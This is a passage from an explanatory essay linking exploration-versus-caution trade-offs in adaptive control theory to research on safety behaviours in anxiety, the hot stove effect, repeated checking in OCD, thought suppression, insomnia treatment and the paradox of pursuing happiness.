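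The data still don't identify a and b separately, because doubling both leaves the ratio unchanged, but this does no harm. In *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026) use this example to extend controller identifiability to problems in which some or all actions have zero cost. They prove that whenever the condition holds, certainty equivalence with a short exploration phase achieves an expected regret of order log² T. They also describe a family of systems in which regret grows as √T even though actions have zero cost.

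The advantage of log² T over √T appears only over long periods. At T = 10,000 the two are about 85 and 100, so which is better depends on the constants. At T = 1,000,000 they are about 191 and 1,000.

An engineer also can't reduce the cost of learning by ignoring the cost of actions. For a = b = 1, the minimum-variance gain is 1, which under the original costs would give an average cost of 2 per step instead of 1.618. Over 10,000 steps, that adds about 3,820, whereas probing adds about 134.

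### When the controller cannot see what it pays for

So far, the controller has been able to observe the whole state. Liu's *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* (November 2026) covers controllers that measure only noisy outputs, and it considers a fixed family of possible systems instead of a shrinking neighbourhood. Regret can then stay bounded or grow in proportion to log T, a power of T, or T itself. The exponents are always rational, and in one of Liu's examples regret grows as T^(1/3). If engineers can specify the family exactly, a finite procedure determines the growth rate before they collect any data.

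If regret grows in proportion to T, the controller never learns what it needs. In Liu's example, the system has two quantities. The first, z, is random, and the controller measures it with noise. The second, h, is penalized, but the controller can't observe it. The next value of h is θz + u plus noise. The best action depends on θ, but θ affects only h, so no probe can reveal it. If θ could be anything from −1 to 1, the safest policy is to do nothing. In the worst case, its regret relative to the best policy for someone who knew θ is 0.25 per step, or 2,500 over 10,000 steps.

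This failure depends on the cost including an unmeasured quantity. Liu proves that if the cost depends only on the measured outputs and the controller's own actions, with fixed weights on all of them, the controller can always learn with regret that grows no faster than √T. When the cost includes an unmeasured quantity, the controller may need a new sensor instead of more probing.

### Designing a probe

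The simplest probe is random noise added to every action. If the system never changes, constant noise is wasteful because it keeps disturbing the system after the controller's estimates are good enough. Liu's November algorithm uses random positive or negative pushes that shrink over time. For families in which regret grows as √T, the controller halves the variance of its probes each time the length of a block of steps quadruples, so the total regret from the probes also grows as √T.

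Much rarer probing can be enough for minimum-variance control. Vignola and colleagues describe a 1986 result by T. L. Lai, who combined certainty equivalence with occasional probes and obtained regret that eventually grows as log T. Their own algorithm probes only at the start. It applies a known safe gain and adds random noise for a number of steps proportional to log T, then switches to certainty equivalence. If the estimates later imply an implausible gain, or the state becomes too large, it returns permanently to the safe gain. A bad start that forced this return could add regret proportional to T, so Vignola and colleagues make the exploration long enough to reduce the probability of failure to 1/T².

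Probes should also target uncertainty about the parameters that most affect the best controller. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) study controllers designed from data collected beforehand, when the sensors reveal only part of the state. They prove a lower limit on how much worse any such controller performs than the best one. The limit depends on how sensitive the best controller is to each parameter and how much information the experiment provides about that parameter. A large experiment can therefore be almost useless if it mainly measures parameters that hardly affect the controller.

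If the system keeps changing, the controller can't phase out probing, because old data become misleading. In the example with a = b = 1, suppose only data from the last 1,000 steps are still relevant. Probing and the remaining errors then add at least about 0.042 per step to the cost, or 2.6% of the total, for as long as the controller runs.

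## Avoiding and checking

A controller that probes performs slightly worse in order to learn. Frightened people usually put safety first and so miss the chance to learn. Someone with panic disorder, a condition of repeated attacks of intense fear, may feel dizzy in a crowded shop and sit down because they expect to faint. The dizziness passes and they don't faint, which could have shown them that the fear was unfounded, but they conclude that sitting down prevented the faint.

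### Safety behaviours

Many people with panic disorder have had dozens of attacks without fainting, having a heart attack or going mad, yet they still expect one of these to happen next time. In *The Importance of Behaviour in the Maintenance of Anxiety and Panic*, Salkovskis (1991) attributed this to the precautions people take when they feel threatened. The precautions would make sense if the danger were real, and when no catastrophe follows, people credit the precautions. Psychologists call these safety behaviours, and they include avoiding a feared place, leaving as soon as anxiety rises, and small protective acts such as holding on to a shopping trolley.

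Patients take precautions that match their fears. *An experimental investigation of the role of safety-seeking behaviours* (Salkovskis, Clark and colleagues, 1999) cites an earlier study in which patients who thought they were about to pass out were more likely than others to hold on to people or objects. Afterwards, such patients may call the attack a near miss and say they would have collapsed if they hadn't tensed their legs.

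Suppose, with invented figures, that a man is 80% sure that his attacks can make him faint. If they can, he expects to faint in 90% of attacks when he takes no precaution; if they can't, he expects never to faint. One attack without a precaution or a faint should lower his belief to about 29%, and a second should lower it to about 4%. But if he sits down every time and thinks that sitting always prevents fainting, he expects not to faint whether or not the danger is real, so getting through attacks without fainting will not change his belief. If he thinks that sitting prevents nine faints out of ten, ten attacks without a faint will only lower his belief to about 61%.

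The man updates his belief correctly on the evidence he has. But he wrongly assumes that sitting down works, and he can't discover this error while he keeps sitting down.

The same act can be harmless if it has a different purpose. Salkovskis and colleagues distinguish avoiding a catastrophe from coping with anxiety. A woman who sits down during a panic attack only to feel calmer doesn't think sitting keeps her from fainting, so each attack can still show her that panic doesn't make her faint.

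### Protection from extinction

Psychologists can create a small fear in the laboratory by showing people a neutral image and following it with a mild electric shock. If the image then keeps appearing without the shock, people usually stop expecting one, a process called extinction. *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs* (Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009) tested whether a precaution interferes with extinction. Participants first learned that a stimulus signalled a shock and that pressing a button would prevent it. The researchers then showed everyone the stimulus without shocks, but only one group had the button.

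In the final test, nobody could press the button. The group that had gone without it earlier no longer expected a shock, but the other group still did, and their skin conductance, which rises with sweating and arousal, responded strongly. Lovibond and colleagues called this protection from extinction. Although both groups had seen the stimulus without a shock, people who press a button to prevent shocks expect none anyway.

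Many anxieties concern things that were never dangerous, so van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of an unnecessary precaution in *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs*. They showed 68 students three coloured squares. A shock followed one square three times out of four and never followed the other two. After all the students had learned to cancel the shock by pressing a button, half could also press it when one of the safe squares appeared. In a final test without the button, these students rated a shock after that safe square as more likely than the control group did. Their expectation was the same as before they got the button, while the control group's had fallen.

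Van Dis and colleagues then combined these results with two earlier experiments, 213 people in all. About a quarter of those who had pressed the button for a safe square came to expect the shock more than before, compared with almost nobody in the control groups. Sitting down could never make the man in the example more afraid, because a day without a faint isn't evidence of danger. Some people may instead treat their own precaution as evidence, reasoning that they wouldn't have pressed the button if there had been nothing to fear.

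The evidence has weaknesses. Van Dis and colleagues tested 100 students and excluded 32, mostly for not using the button as intended. With those students included, the groups still differed in the final test, but no longer in how their expectations had changed over time. The final test found no difference in skin conductance, so the effect appeared only in what people said they expected.

A precaution that makes a harm impossible also keeps people from finding out whether it would have occurred. One that only makes the harm less severe should interfere less, because people can still see whether it occurs. In both experiments reported in *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* (2018), precautions that ruled out the threat prevented extinction. In the second, a precaution that made the threat less severe prevented extinction in some participants but not in others.

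Having control over a threat can sometimes reduce later fear. In *Individual differences in blink rate modulate the effect of instrumental control on subsequent Pavlovian responding*, one group learned to avoid shocks with a keyboard response, while the shocks ended in the same way for a second group that had no control. The next day, when neither group could respond, fear reactions returned only in the second group. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that avoiding a threat always preserves the fear of it. Having had control may make people less reactive even if it doesn't correct what they believe, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate reduced reactivity from corrected beliefs.

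A precaution can also outlast the fear that prompted it. Vervliet and Indekeu (2015) found in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* that people kept using an easy avoidance response after fear extinction. If pressing a button has no downside, even a slight remaining doubt is enough reason to press it.

### Removing precautions in therapy

The standard psychological treatment for these fears is exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly face what they fear and learn that the harm they expect doesn't happen. Exposure tests the fear best when the patient makes a prediction that could prove false. The Association for Psychological Science's *Exposure Therapy Challenges Patient Expectations* contrasts "I will get a heart attack and die" with "something bad will happen", which no exercise could disprove. In the study it describes, 97.4% of patients reported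 expecting less threat after exposure.

If precautions spoil the test, exposure should work better without them. Salkovskis and colleagues tried this with 18 patients who had panic disorder and avoided places such as shops and busy streets. Each patient spent 15 minutes in a feared situation. Nine dropped their precautions to see whether the catastrophe they feared would happen, and the other nine carried on as usual. The therapists told both groups there was no chance of the catastrophe.

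Anxiety during the 15 minutes was similar in the two groups. But when the patients returned to a feared situation within two days, those who had dropped their precautions were much less anxious and believed less in the catastrophe, while the others had hardly changed. However, the groups had also received different explanations. Therapists told the patients who dropped their precautions that these kept them from discovering the truth, and told the others that anxiety fades with time. Salkovskis and colleagues suspected that both the explanation and the change in behaviour mattered, and called for a replication because the sample was small.

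Later results were mixed. *Failure to replicate the deleterious effects of safety behaviors in exposure therapy* describes an experiment with 58 students who were afraid of enclosed spaces. One group had exposure alone, one had safety behaviours available and one used them. All three groups improved substantially, and their fear fell by amounts that did not differ significantly. *The use of safety-seeking behavior in exposure-based treatments*, a meta-analysis of 20 studies, compared both removing and adding safety behaviours with letting patients behave as they normally would. Outcomes were 0.31 standard deviations better when the behaviours were removed, a small effect, but neither comparison was statistically significant.

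*Safety behaviour* (Rachman, Radomsky and Shafran, 2008) accepts that precautions can get in the way of therapy but argues against rejecting all of them. A patient who refuses to enter a room with a spider learns nothing about spiders, so gloves that get the patient through the door may allow more learning than they prevent. *Keep Your Eye on the Target* (Milosevic and Radomsky, 2013) reports some support for this from an experiment in which people's targeted beliefs about spiders ended up weaker with safety gear than without it. A person whose gloves protect against a bite can still see whether the spider leaps at them.

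Blakey and Abramowitz (2016), in *The effects of safety behaviors during exposure therapy for anxiety*, also describe the research as mixed, but they conclude that safety behaviours tend to interfere with treatment and advise therapists to phase them out as soon as patients are willing. This seems a sensible compromise, because gloves are most useful before the patient first approaches the spider and become an obstacle once the patient can manage without them.

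Data from ordinary treatment support the same conclusion but can't establish the cause. Brahm and colleagues collected 7,301 worksheets from 639 patients, who recorded after each exposure exercise whether they had used a safety behaviour. About half used one in the first exercise, although their therapists had told them not to, and the proportion fell during treatment. Patients who used safety behaviours more often improved less. They were also more frightened before and during the exercises, so severe anxiety may have caused both the safety behaviours and the smaller improvement. *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD* describes a similar association in children, where the cause is also uncertain.

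In *Evaluating the effectiveness of a focused CBT training for panic disorder* (Aslam, Jenkin and colleagues, 2025), therapists in two English health services treated patients' behaviours according to their purpose. They helped patients drop safety behaviours, which are meant to prevent a catastrophe, but allowed behaviours that helped patients approach what they feared. Of the 46 patients who began treatment in the trial, 73% recovered with the new treatment and 35% with the usual one. The number of safety behaviours patients still used at the end of treatment predicted how much their panic had changed, but the number of approach-supporting behaviours did not.

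This fits the distinction between coping and avoiding catastrophe, but the trial didn't test that distinction on its own, because the new approach also involved specially trained therapists. Fewer safety behaviours may also result from recovery rather than cause it, since people who have recovered have less reason to take precautions. The comparison is also weaker because, after random assignment, the team excluded nine of the 36 patients assigned to the new treatment and three of the 36 assigned to the usual one when panic turned out not to be their main problem.

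### The hot stove effect

Learners can also cut off their own feedback without being afraid. People stop trying things that have gone badly, so they correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's observation that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

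Suppose a risky option yields +3 or −1 with equal chance, while a safe option always yields 0. The risky option is better because it yields 1 on average. A learner starts with the risky option and switches to the safe one for good if its total falls below zero. Half the time, this happens on the first draw. The safe option provides no information about the risky one, so the learner never finds out that the risky one is better.

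After a first win, the total is 3, and it has to fall by four points before the learner gives up. Since it can only fall one point at a time, the probability q of ever giving up satisfies

q = ½ + ½q⁴

which gives q ≈ 0.54. More than half of all learners therefore abandon the better option, and over nine in ten of those do so after a single draw. If many learners follow this rule for a long time, their average estimate of the risky option ends up at about −0.05, although its true value is 1 and every draw was fair.

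With the payoffs reversed, the risky option pays +1 or −3 and is worse than the safe one. Half the learners start with a win and overestimate the risky option, so they try it again and soon lose. All of them eventually give it up, after about 2.8 more draws on average. Their overestimate gets corrected because it leads them to keep drawing, which an underestimate would have prevented.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that the bias remains even if a bad impression only makes the learner take a smaller sample, rather than quit. In the first example, suppose the learner takes three more draws after a win but only one more after a loss, then averages all the results. The final estimate averages 1.5 after a first win and 0 after a first loss, so the overall average is 0.75. With three more draws in either case, it would be 1, the correct value. Each extra draw is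 equally informative, but one draw dilutes the first loss less than three would.

Giving up after a loss can still be sensible if the learner has few choices left, because there is little time to use anything more they learn. A good policy can therefore leave people with beliefs that are too pessimistic on average. The same paper cites studies that use the hot stove effect to explain how much risk company executives take and why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who trusts a stranger soon finds out whether it was a mistake, but those who refuse rarely learn what would have happened.

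Losses may matter more than missed gains. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had people draw balls from two bags with identical contents. In the first 16 draws, the computer showed them one bag 12 times and the other four times, which led them to associate the first bag with the more common colour. They then learned which colour affected their pay and made 84 draws of their own.

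In the first experiment, with 300 people, one colour earned points and the other did nothing. The false belief faded until it was no longer statistically detectable. In the second, with 301 people, one colour lost points and the other did nothing. When losses were common, people sampled both bags and corrected their belief. When losses were rare, the belief barely changed over 84 draws. At the start, people thought the chance of drawing the common, harmless colour was about 9 percentage points higher from the bag they had seen more often, and at the end they still thought it was 7 points higher.

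People have little reason to try the other bag when the one they're using seldom causes a loss, much as an anxious person has little reason to drop a precaution after an uneventful week. But the difference between gains and losses is less certain than it looks. In the version of the first experiment where gains were common, the final gap was 4 points, which wasn't significantly different from zero but isn't far from 7.

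### Learning traps

In the hot stove effect, the learner is wrong about an option they have stopped trying. People can also be wrong about what makes an option bad. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) use the term "learning trap" for a false belief that persists despite long experience. They studied one that arises from selective attention.

Slides published by the Becker Friedman Institute (2025) describe the task as a series of packages that people can open or leave alone. People lose a point for opening a blue square package, gain a point for opening any other package, and score nothing for leaving one unopened. Someone who loses a point on a blue square may conclude that blue packages are bad. If they then avoid everything blue, they never find out that blue packages of other shapes are safe.

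Suppose half the packages are blue, half are square, and the two features are independent. Someone who avoids only blue squares earns an average of 0.75 points per package, opened or not, while someone who avoids everything blue earns 0.5, the same as they would by opening every package. But the second person's rule seems to work perfectly to them, because every package they open earns a point and they never open the blue packages that would show the rule is wrong.

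People tended to pay attention to one feature when they received feedback only on the packages they opened, but to both when they also learned what was in the packages they had left alone. The packages and payoffs were the same, which is good evidence that the missing feedback was responsible. But the trap is hard to remove when people still have to open a package to learn what is in it. Rich and Gureckis found that people kept falling into it despite several interventions that should have helped.

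*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* reports three studies in which preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned more about how the task worked. Exploring also led to more losses, so the adults' caution had some short-term benefit.

### Repeated checking

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may check the stove again and again without ever feeling sure it is off, even though a glance at the knobs is enough to tell. The checking itself seems to be part of the reason, although it looks like the opposite of avoiding a test.

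Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt tested this in 2003 with healthy volunteers and a gas stove on a computer screen. Some volunteers checked the stove over and over, while others repeatedly checked a set of light bulbs. Everyone then checked the stove one last time and answered questions about it. The repeated stove checkers remembered which knobs they had checked about as accurately as the others. But according to *What Checkers Actually Check*, their memories became less vivid and less detailed, and the checkers trusted those memories less.

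A likely explanation is that repetition makes each check less distinctive. A person who has checked the stove once can recall the position of a particular knob, but after 20 similar checks they know that the stove is off and can't picture the last time they looked. If they judge a memory's reliability by its vividness, they will doubt what they correctly remember.

Whether checking is self-defeating depends on the goal. Someone who only wants the stove to be off achieves that with the first check, and further checks waste time. But if they want to feel certain, each further check can make certainty harder to reach. The stove is off and they remember it accurately, but their sense of how well they remember is no longer reliable.

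*Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* reports that several later studies replicated the loss of confidence, both with checks of real objects and with mental checks. It also describes an experiment on repeated cleaning, in which people became more confident over time in their memory of items they hadn't cleaned repeatedly, but not of items they had, although they remembered both equally well.

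It is uncertain whether memory stays accurate after repeated checking. *The Paradoxical Effect of Repeated Body Checking on Subjective Uncertainty* extends the method to people who repeatedly check parts of their own body and compares them with a group that checked objects. Overall, 95.45% of participants correctly recalled the last body part they had checked, and recall didn't change significantly in either group. Scores were so high that the question was probably too easy to reveal a small change in memory. In the object-checking group, the change was moderate in size and not far from significance (p = 0.08), so the result doesn't rule out an effect on accuracy.

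Low confidence in turn leads to more checking. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* describes an experiment by Cuttler and colleagues in which undermining people's confidence in their memory increased their doubt and their urges to check. Together with van den Hout and Kindt's result, this completes a loop in which doubt and checking increase each other. The experiments used short sessions and mostly healthy volunteers, so they are better evidence for how checking persists than for how OCD begins.

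The loop may also make checking less useful for finding real mistakes. In *Joint contributions of metacognition and self-beliefs to uncertainty-guided checking behavior*, volunteers made visual judgements of varying difficulty and could check their answers. A good strategy is to check more when the judgement is hard. People who generally distrusted their own minds adjusted their checking less to the difficulty. The effect was small and only just significant (p = 0.039), but we would expect it if their doubts depended less on the judgement in front of them.

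## Unwanted thoughts, sleep and happiness

People have some goals about their own minds, such as not thinking about something, falling asleep or being happy. Unlike checking whether a stove is off, checking on these goals can change the result, because a person has to check with the same mind they are trying to control.

### Ironic process theory

In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and three colleagues asked students to spend five minutes saying aloud whatever came into their heads while trying not to think of a white bear. The students rang a bell whenever they mentioned or thought of one, which happened more than once a minute on average. They then spent five minutes trying to think of a white bear, and thought of one more often than students who had tried to from the start. Psychologists call this increase the rebound effect.

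Wegner later explained such failures with ironic process theory. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) illustrates the theory with dieting. A dieter who wants to stop thinking about food may deliberately think about a holiday instead, which takes effort. Meanwhile, a second process automatically searches for thoughts of food, so that the dieter can turn back to the holiday if one appears. This search takes almost no effort, but it keeps the idea of food active, which makes the dieter more likely to think about food.

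In this theory, the monitor itself creates a disturbance, which the effortful process normally cancels. Stress, time pressure or a second task uses up attention and weakens the effortful process, but the monitor's automatic search continues. Suppression should therefore fail when people have other demands on their attention (mental load).

In 1992, Wegner and Ralph Erber asked some people to avoid thinking of a particular word and others to concentrate on it. Everyone then replied to a series of prompts with the first word that came to mind. Those avoiding the word gave it less often than those concentrating on it when they had time to answer, but more often under time pressure.

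### How often suppression fails

Wang and colleagues combined 31 studies, published between 1987 and 2015, that compared people suppressing a thought with people concentrating on it. In the table, a positive figure means the thought was more frequent or came to mind more easily among those who had to suppress it.

| When the thought was measured | Difference in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
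|---|---|---|
| During suppression, without mental load | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
| During suppression, with mental load | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 |
| After suppression | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.35 |

The first two rows fit the theory, but they don't show whether suppression is self-defeating. That would take a comparison with people who weren't trying to control the thought. Wang and colleagues excluded studies that used only such a comparison, because people thinking freely have no goal to fail at. The figure of 0.34 therefore combines two failures under load, since suppressors think of the target more and concentrators think of it less. The suppressors might have thought of the target at least as often if they hadn't tried to suppress it.

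*The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025), a research review, reports that suppression generally works while people are doing it, provided that no other mental task takes up their attention. Under these conditions, they usually have the unwanted thought less often than people who are free to think about anything.

The evidence for a rebound after suppression is weaker. An earlier meta-analysis, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, found a small to moderate effect, which was no larger in people with clinical diagnoses. But small studies that find nothing often go unpublished, and when Wang and colleagues corrected for this, the rebound was no longer statistically significant. They caution that the correction can be imprecise when results vary as much as these do. According to Niczyporuk, the effect was reversed in 18% of cases in the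 earlier meta-analysis and 46% in the later one. Purdon (2020), in *Thought Suppression*, also considers the results highly inconsistent and attributes much of this to how researchers ran the experiments.

Even when a rebound occurs, the monitor may not be the cause. If someone looks at a computer to avoid thinking of a white bear, the computer may later remind them of the bear. In a second experiment in 1987, Wegner's team told some students to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind, and their rebound was smaller. This fits the explanation that distractions become reminders, since these students had only one distraction.

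Another possibility is that people want to think about whatever they are told not to think about. *Taming the white bear* reports experiments on reducing resistance to such instructions, and suggests that people who give themselves permission to have a forbidden thought may be able to suppress it even under mental load.

A third explanation is that people misinterpret their unwanted thoughts. People who think of a white bear while trying not to may conclude that they must want to think about it, and then do so more once they are free to. If they hadn't been trying to avoid the thought, they would probably attach no importance to it. In this account, pursuing the goal makes the thought misleading evidence of what they want, whereas in Wegner's theory, monitoring for the thought undermines the goal. The experiments have not settled which of these explanations is right.

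### Training people to suppress fears

A different kind of experiment suggests that suppression can have lasting benefits. In the think/no-think task, people learn pairs of words and then see the first word of some pairs. Each time, they either recall the second word or try to keep it out of mind. In a later test, they remember the suppressed words less well than words from pairs they didn't see in the middle stage.

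Niczyporuk describes two meta-analyses that found a small to moderate effect of this kind in healthy people. The forgetting persisted even when researchers paid participants for every word they recalled, so people weren't withholding words they remembered. Some laboratories have failed to find the effect, and a large multi-site replication is under way. Still, Niczyporuk considers the effect more reliable than the rebound.

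The two tasks make different demands on the monitor. Someone avoiding a white bear has to remember for several minutes what not to think about, and the instructions name it. In the think/no-think task, each attempt lasts a few seconds and begins with a cue, so people don't have to keep monitoring their thoughts between attempts. The instructions also never name the word people have to suppress.

Mamat and Anderson (*Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, 2023) adapted this method to people's real fears during the COVID-19 pandemic. They asked 120 adults from 16 countries to list events they feared, neutral events and events they hoped for, each with a cue word. Over three days of online training, 61 people practised suppressing some of their fears and 59 practised suppressing neutral events. Each time a cue appeared, for four seconds, participants recognised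 the event it referred to, then blocked any further thoughts or images of it. They repeated this 36 times for each event.

Afterwards, participants remembered fewer details of the suppressed events than of comparable events they had not suppressed. The suppressed events had also become less vivid and less upsetting by comparison. These effects were modest. Partial eta-squared, a measure of the share of variance explained, was 0.066 for memory, 0.053 for vividness and 0.034 for emotion.

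An average could hide a rebound in some people, so Mamat and Anderson also looked at individual results. Of the 61 people who had suppressed fears, six found those fears more vivid afterwards, but five reported the same for fears they had left alone. Fifteen were more anxious about the suppressed fears, and the same number were more anxious about the others. After three months, the suppressed fears no longer differed from the rest, so the effect specific to them had worn off without a rebound.

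People also reported less anxiety and depression after training, and the improvement in depression remained at three months. It is unclear why this outlasted the effect on the fears. According to *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, over 80% of participants said they kept using the technique in their own lives, which may be part of the reason. People with high anxiety or post-traumatic stress related to the pandemic benefited most and for longest, and these are the groups in whom therapists might most expect suppression to backfire.

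This is good evidence against a general ban on suppression, but it comes from a single study that relied on self-reported mental health. Other research finds that suppression works less well in people with psychological disorders. One of the meta-analyses that Niczyporuk describes found no significant forgetting across clinical and subclinical groups in the think/no-think task. People with post-traumatic stress disorder or OCD often keep having intrusive thoughts despite trying to suppress them, and exposure is an effective treatment for both disorders.

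Many questionnaire studies also associate suppression with poor mental health, but the usual questionnaire mixes questions about trying to suppress thoughts with questions about having unwanted ones. Niczyporuk finds that when researchers separate the two, symptoms are mostly related to having unwanted thoughts. People who have more unwanted thoughts also have more to suppress, so the association doesn't show that suppression is harmful.

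Suppression works best in brief attempts by people who can give it their full attention. It is most likely to fail when they are under mental load or already have persistent intrusive thoughts. In the white bear experiments, the main possible harm is that monitoring for the thought makes it harder to suppress. Suppressing a fear, like avoiding a feared situation, can harm monitoring itself by keeping people from finding out whether the fear is justified. Someone who stops imagining that they will lose their job may feel better, but they have learned nothing about whether the job is safe and may fail to prepare if it isn't.

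### Trying to fall asleep

A person who checks whether they are asleep will always find that they are awake, because they must be awake to check. The check therefore gives them no new information, and it requires some of the alertness they are trying to lose.

In 1996, Ansfield, Wegner and Bowser tested whether ironic process theory applies to sleep. They asked people without sleep problems to fall asleep either as quickly as possible or whenever they liked. Some listened to restful music, while others heard marches as a mental load. Among those who heard marches, people trying to fall asleep quickly took longer than the others. People who tried to fall asleep quickly while listening to restful music had no such difficulty.

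Trying to sleep is therefore not always self-defeating, but the result suggests how insomnia could persist. Someone who has slept badly for weeks may go to bed determined to fall asleep quickly but also worried about the next day, which is a mental load. Colin Espie and colleagues proposed in 2006 that insomnia persists partly because people with insomnia, unlike good sleepers, pay attention to sleep, intend to sleep and then try to make it happen. Researchers call the last part sleep effort.

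Paradoxical intention is a treatment meant to remove the effort to fall asleep. The patient goes to bed as usual, lies comfortably in the dark and gently tries to stay awake, without getting up or doing anything stimulating. Lying awake no longer counts as failure, so the patient has less reason to worry about it or to check whether they are falling asleep.

In a 1979 trial, Turner and Ascher compared paradoxical intention with relaxation training and with stimulus control, in which patients use the bed only for sleeping and get up if they can't sleep. All three treatments helped more than a placebo or a waiting list, and none was clearly better than the others. In a 2022 meta-analysis of ten trials of paradoxical intention, Jansson-Fröjmark and colleagues found large improvements in the main symptoms of insomnia compared with no treatment, and smaller, often moderate ones compared with other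 treatments. Anxiety about failing to sleep also fell greatly. They called for better trials because many of these were small and old.

It is less certain that people actually fall asleep sooner. In 2003, Broomfield and Espie assigned 34 people who had trouble falling asleep either to two weeks of paradoxical intention or to a control group. The treatment reduced sleep effort and anxiety about sleep, and people who received it tended to report falling asleep sooner. But wrist motion sensors showed no difference between the groups. These sensors are crude and may have missed a real difference, because someone lying awake may hardly move. Or anxious people may overestimate how long they lie awake, and the treatment may have made their estimates more accurate.

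Checking whether sleep has come helps to keep a person awake, so monitoring this goal makes it harder to achieve. Trying to sleep may also make the monitoring less accurate, if worry about sleep makes a short wait seem long. A person with insomnia could then overestimate the problem and try harder to sleep, which would make the insomnia worse. A recording of brain activity could reveal the mistake the next morning, because the sleeper doesn't have to check anything during the night.

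### Inspecting one's own feelings

Philosophers have long suspected that happiness is also hard to reach by aiming at it. Henry Sidgwick called this the paradox of hedonism, and Jon Elster later extended the idea to other states that arise only as by-products. The experiment by Schooler and colleagues with Stravinsky's music gave the paradox some support, but it couldn't show whether monitoring had changed people's feelings or only their reports of them.

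Schooler and colleagues also describe experiments in which inspecting a feeling seems to make reports of it less accurate. In one, people tasted and rated five strawberry jams, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with those of expert tasters. When people first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was only 0.16. They may have lost touch with their own reactions and relied on reasons that were easy to put into words.

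However, people who disagree with experts aren't necessarily wrong about what they enjoy. A second experiment therefore compared people's first opinions with their own later ones. People chose an art poster to take home, and those who had analysed their reasons before choosing were less satisfied with their posters two weeks later and less likely to have hung them up. By then, the effect of the analysis had probably worn off.

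In another study, people who analysed why they rated a romantic relationship as they did became worse at predicting how they would rate it later. When they had to give their rating within three seconds, they predicted as well as people who had done no analysis. People may therefore judge their feelings more accurately when they answer quickly than when they consider them carefully.

These experiments are about a third kind of interference, in which trying to monitor a feeling makes people worse at monitoring it. Whether monitoring also harms the feeling itself is a separate question. Schooler and colleagues cite a 1974 study in which people found cartoons less funny when they had to scrutinise their own amusement, but the only evidence of their amusement was again their own reports.

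### New Year's Eve

Schooler and colleagues also looked outside the laboratory for the effects of pursuing happiness. In the last week of 1999, they asked 475 people how they planned to celebrate the new year and how much they expected to enjoy it. Over the next two months, they asked how it had gone. 83% had enjoyed it less than they expected. On a ten-point scale, the average shortfall was 2.43 points for people who had planned a big party, 1.57 for those who had planned a small celebration and 0.9 for those who had planned none.

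*The paradox of pursuing happiness* (Zerwas and Ford, 2021) cites this study as showing that people with the biggest plans were the least happy afterwards. But the study's researchers analysed disappointment, which is enjoyment minus expected enjoyment. People with high expectations can be more disappointed than others and still enjoy the evening more.

The study's own regression suggests that this happened. For each extra point of expected enjoyment, the difference between actual and expected enjoyment fell by 0.82 points. Write A for actual enjoyment and E for expected enjoyment. With the other variables held constant,

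A − E = constant − 0.82E

and therefore

A = constant + 0.18E

People who expected to enjoy the evening one point more enjoyed it about 0.18 points more. Their expectations were far too high, but there is no sign that these expectations reduced their enjoyment.

The preparation result is better evidence that effort can backfire. Among people with the same expectations, those who planned to spend more time preparing enjoyed the evening less (p = 0.023). Even this could have another cause, since hosts spend more time preparing than guests and may have a more tiring night.

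### Wanting to be happy

In *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?*, Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011) tried to change how much people valued happiness, in order to separate cause from correlation. They gave 69 women a fake newspaper article. One version claimed that happier people were more successful, healthy and popular, while the other made the same claims about people who make accurate judgements. Each woman then watched a two-minute film clip of either a figure skater winning a gold medal or a man losing his wife.

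Among the women who watched the skater, those who had read about happiness had a ratio of positive to negative feelings about 0.8 standard deviations lower than the others. They also gave lower ratings to two abstract shapes, which the researchers used as an indirect measure of mood. The article made no significant difference to women who watched the sad clip.

Mauss and colleagues attribute this to disappointment. Someone who badly wants a good grade can be disappointed with their progress and still get the grade, but disappointment at not being happier is itself a form of unhappiness. This disappointment should also be strongest when people have every reason to be happy. Someone who feels low at their own birthday party can't blame their circumstances, as a bereaved person can, and may think that something is wrong with them.

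The women who had read about happiness reported trying harder to feel good during both films, but they felt worse only during the happy one. Mauss and colleagues conclude that the harm came from judging the result rather than from the effort itself. Disappointment statistically accounted for the effect on reported feelings, but it was only weakly related to the ratings of the shapes, so something else may have affected those. The main comparison involved only 35 women, so the true effect could be much smaller.

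A separate survey of 59 women found a similar pattern. Among women under little stress, those who valued happiness most had lower well-being, with standardised coefficients of −0.60 for life satisfaction and −0.76 for psychological well-being. Among women under a lot of stress, the coefficients were close to zero. But one of the seven statements used to measure how much people valued happiness was "I would like to be happier than I generally am". Unhappy people are likely to agree with this no matter how much they value happiness, which could account for part of the association.

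### A feedback model of happiness

Zerwas and Ford describe the pursuit of happiness as a feedback loop with three parts, each of which can fail. A person first sets a goal for how happy they want to be. They may set it too high, or try to feel happy in a situation, such as a confrontation, that calls for a different emotion.

The second part is regulation, meaning whatever the person does to become happier. People are often wrong about what works. For example, most expect spending money on themselves to make them happier than spending it on others, although studies have found the opposite. People who value happiness highly also tend to combine methods that work against each other, sometimes savouring good feelings and sometimes dampening them.

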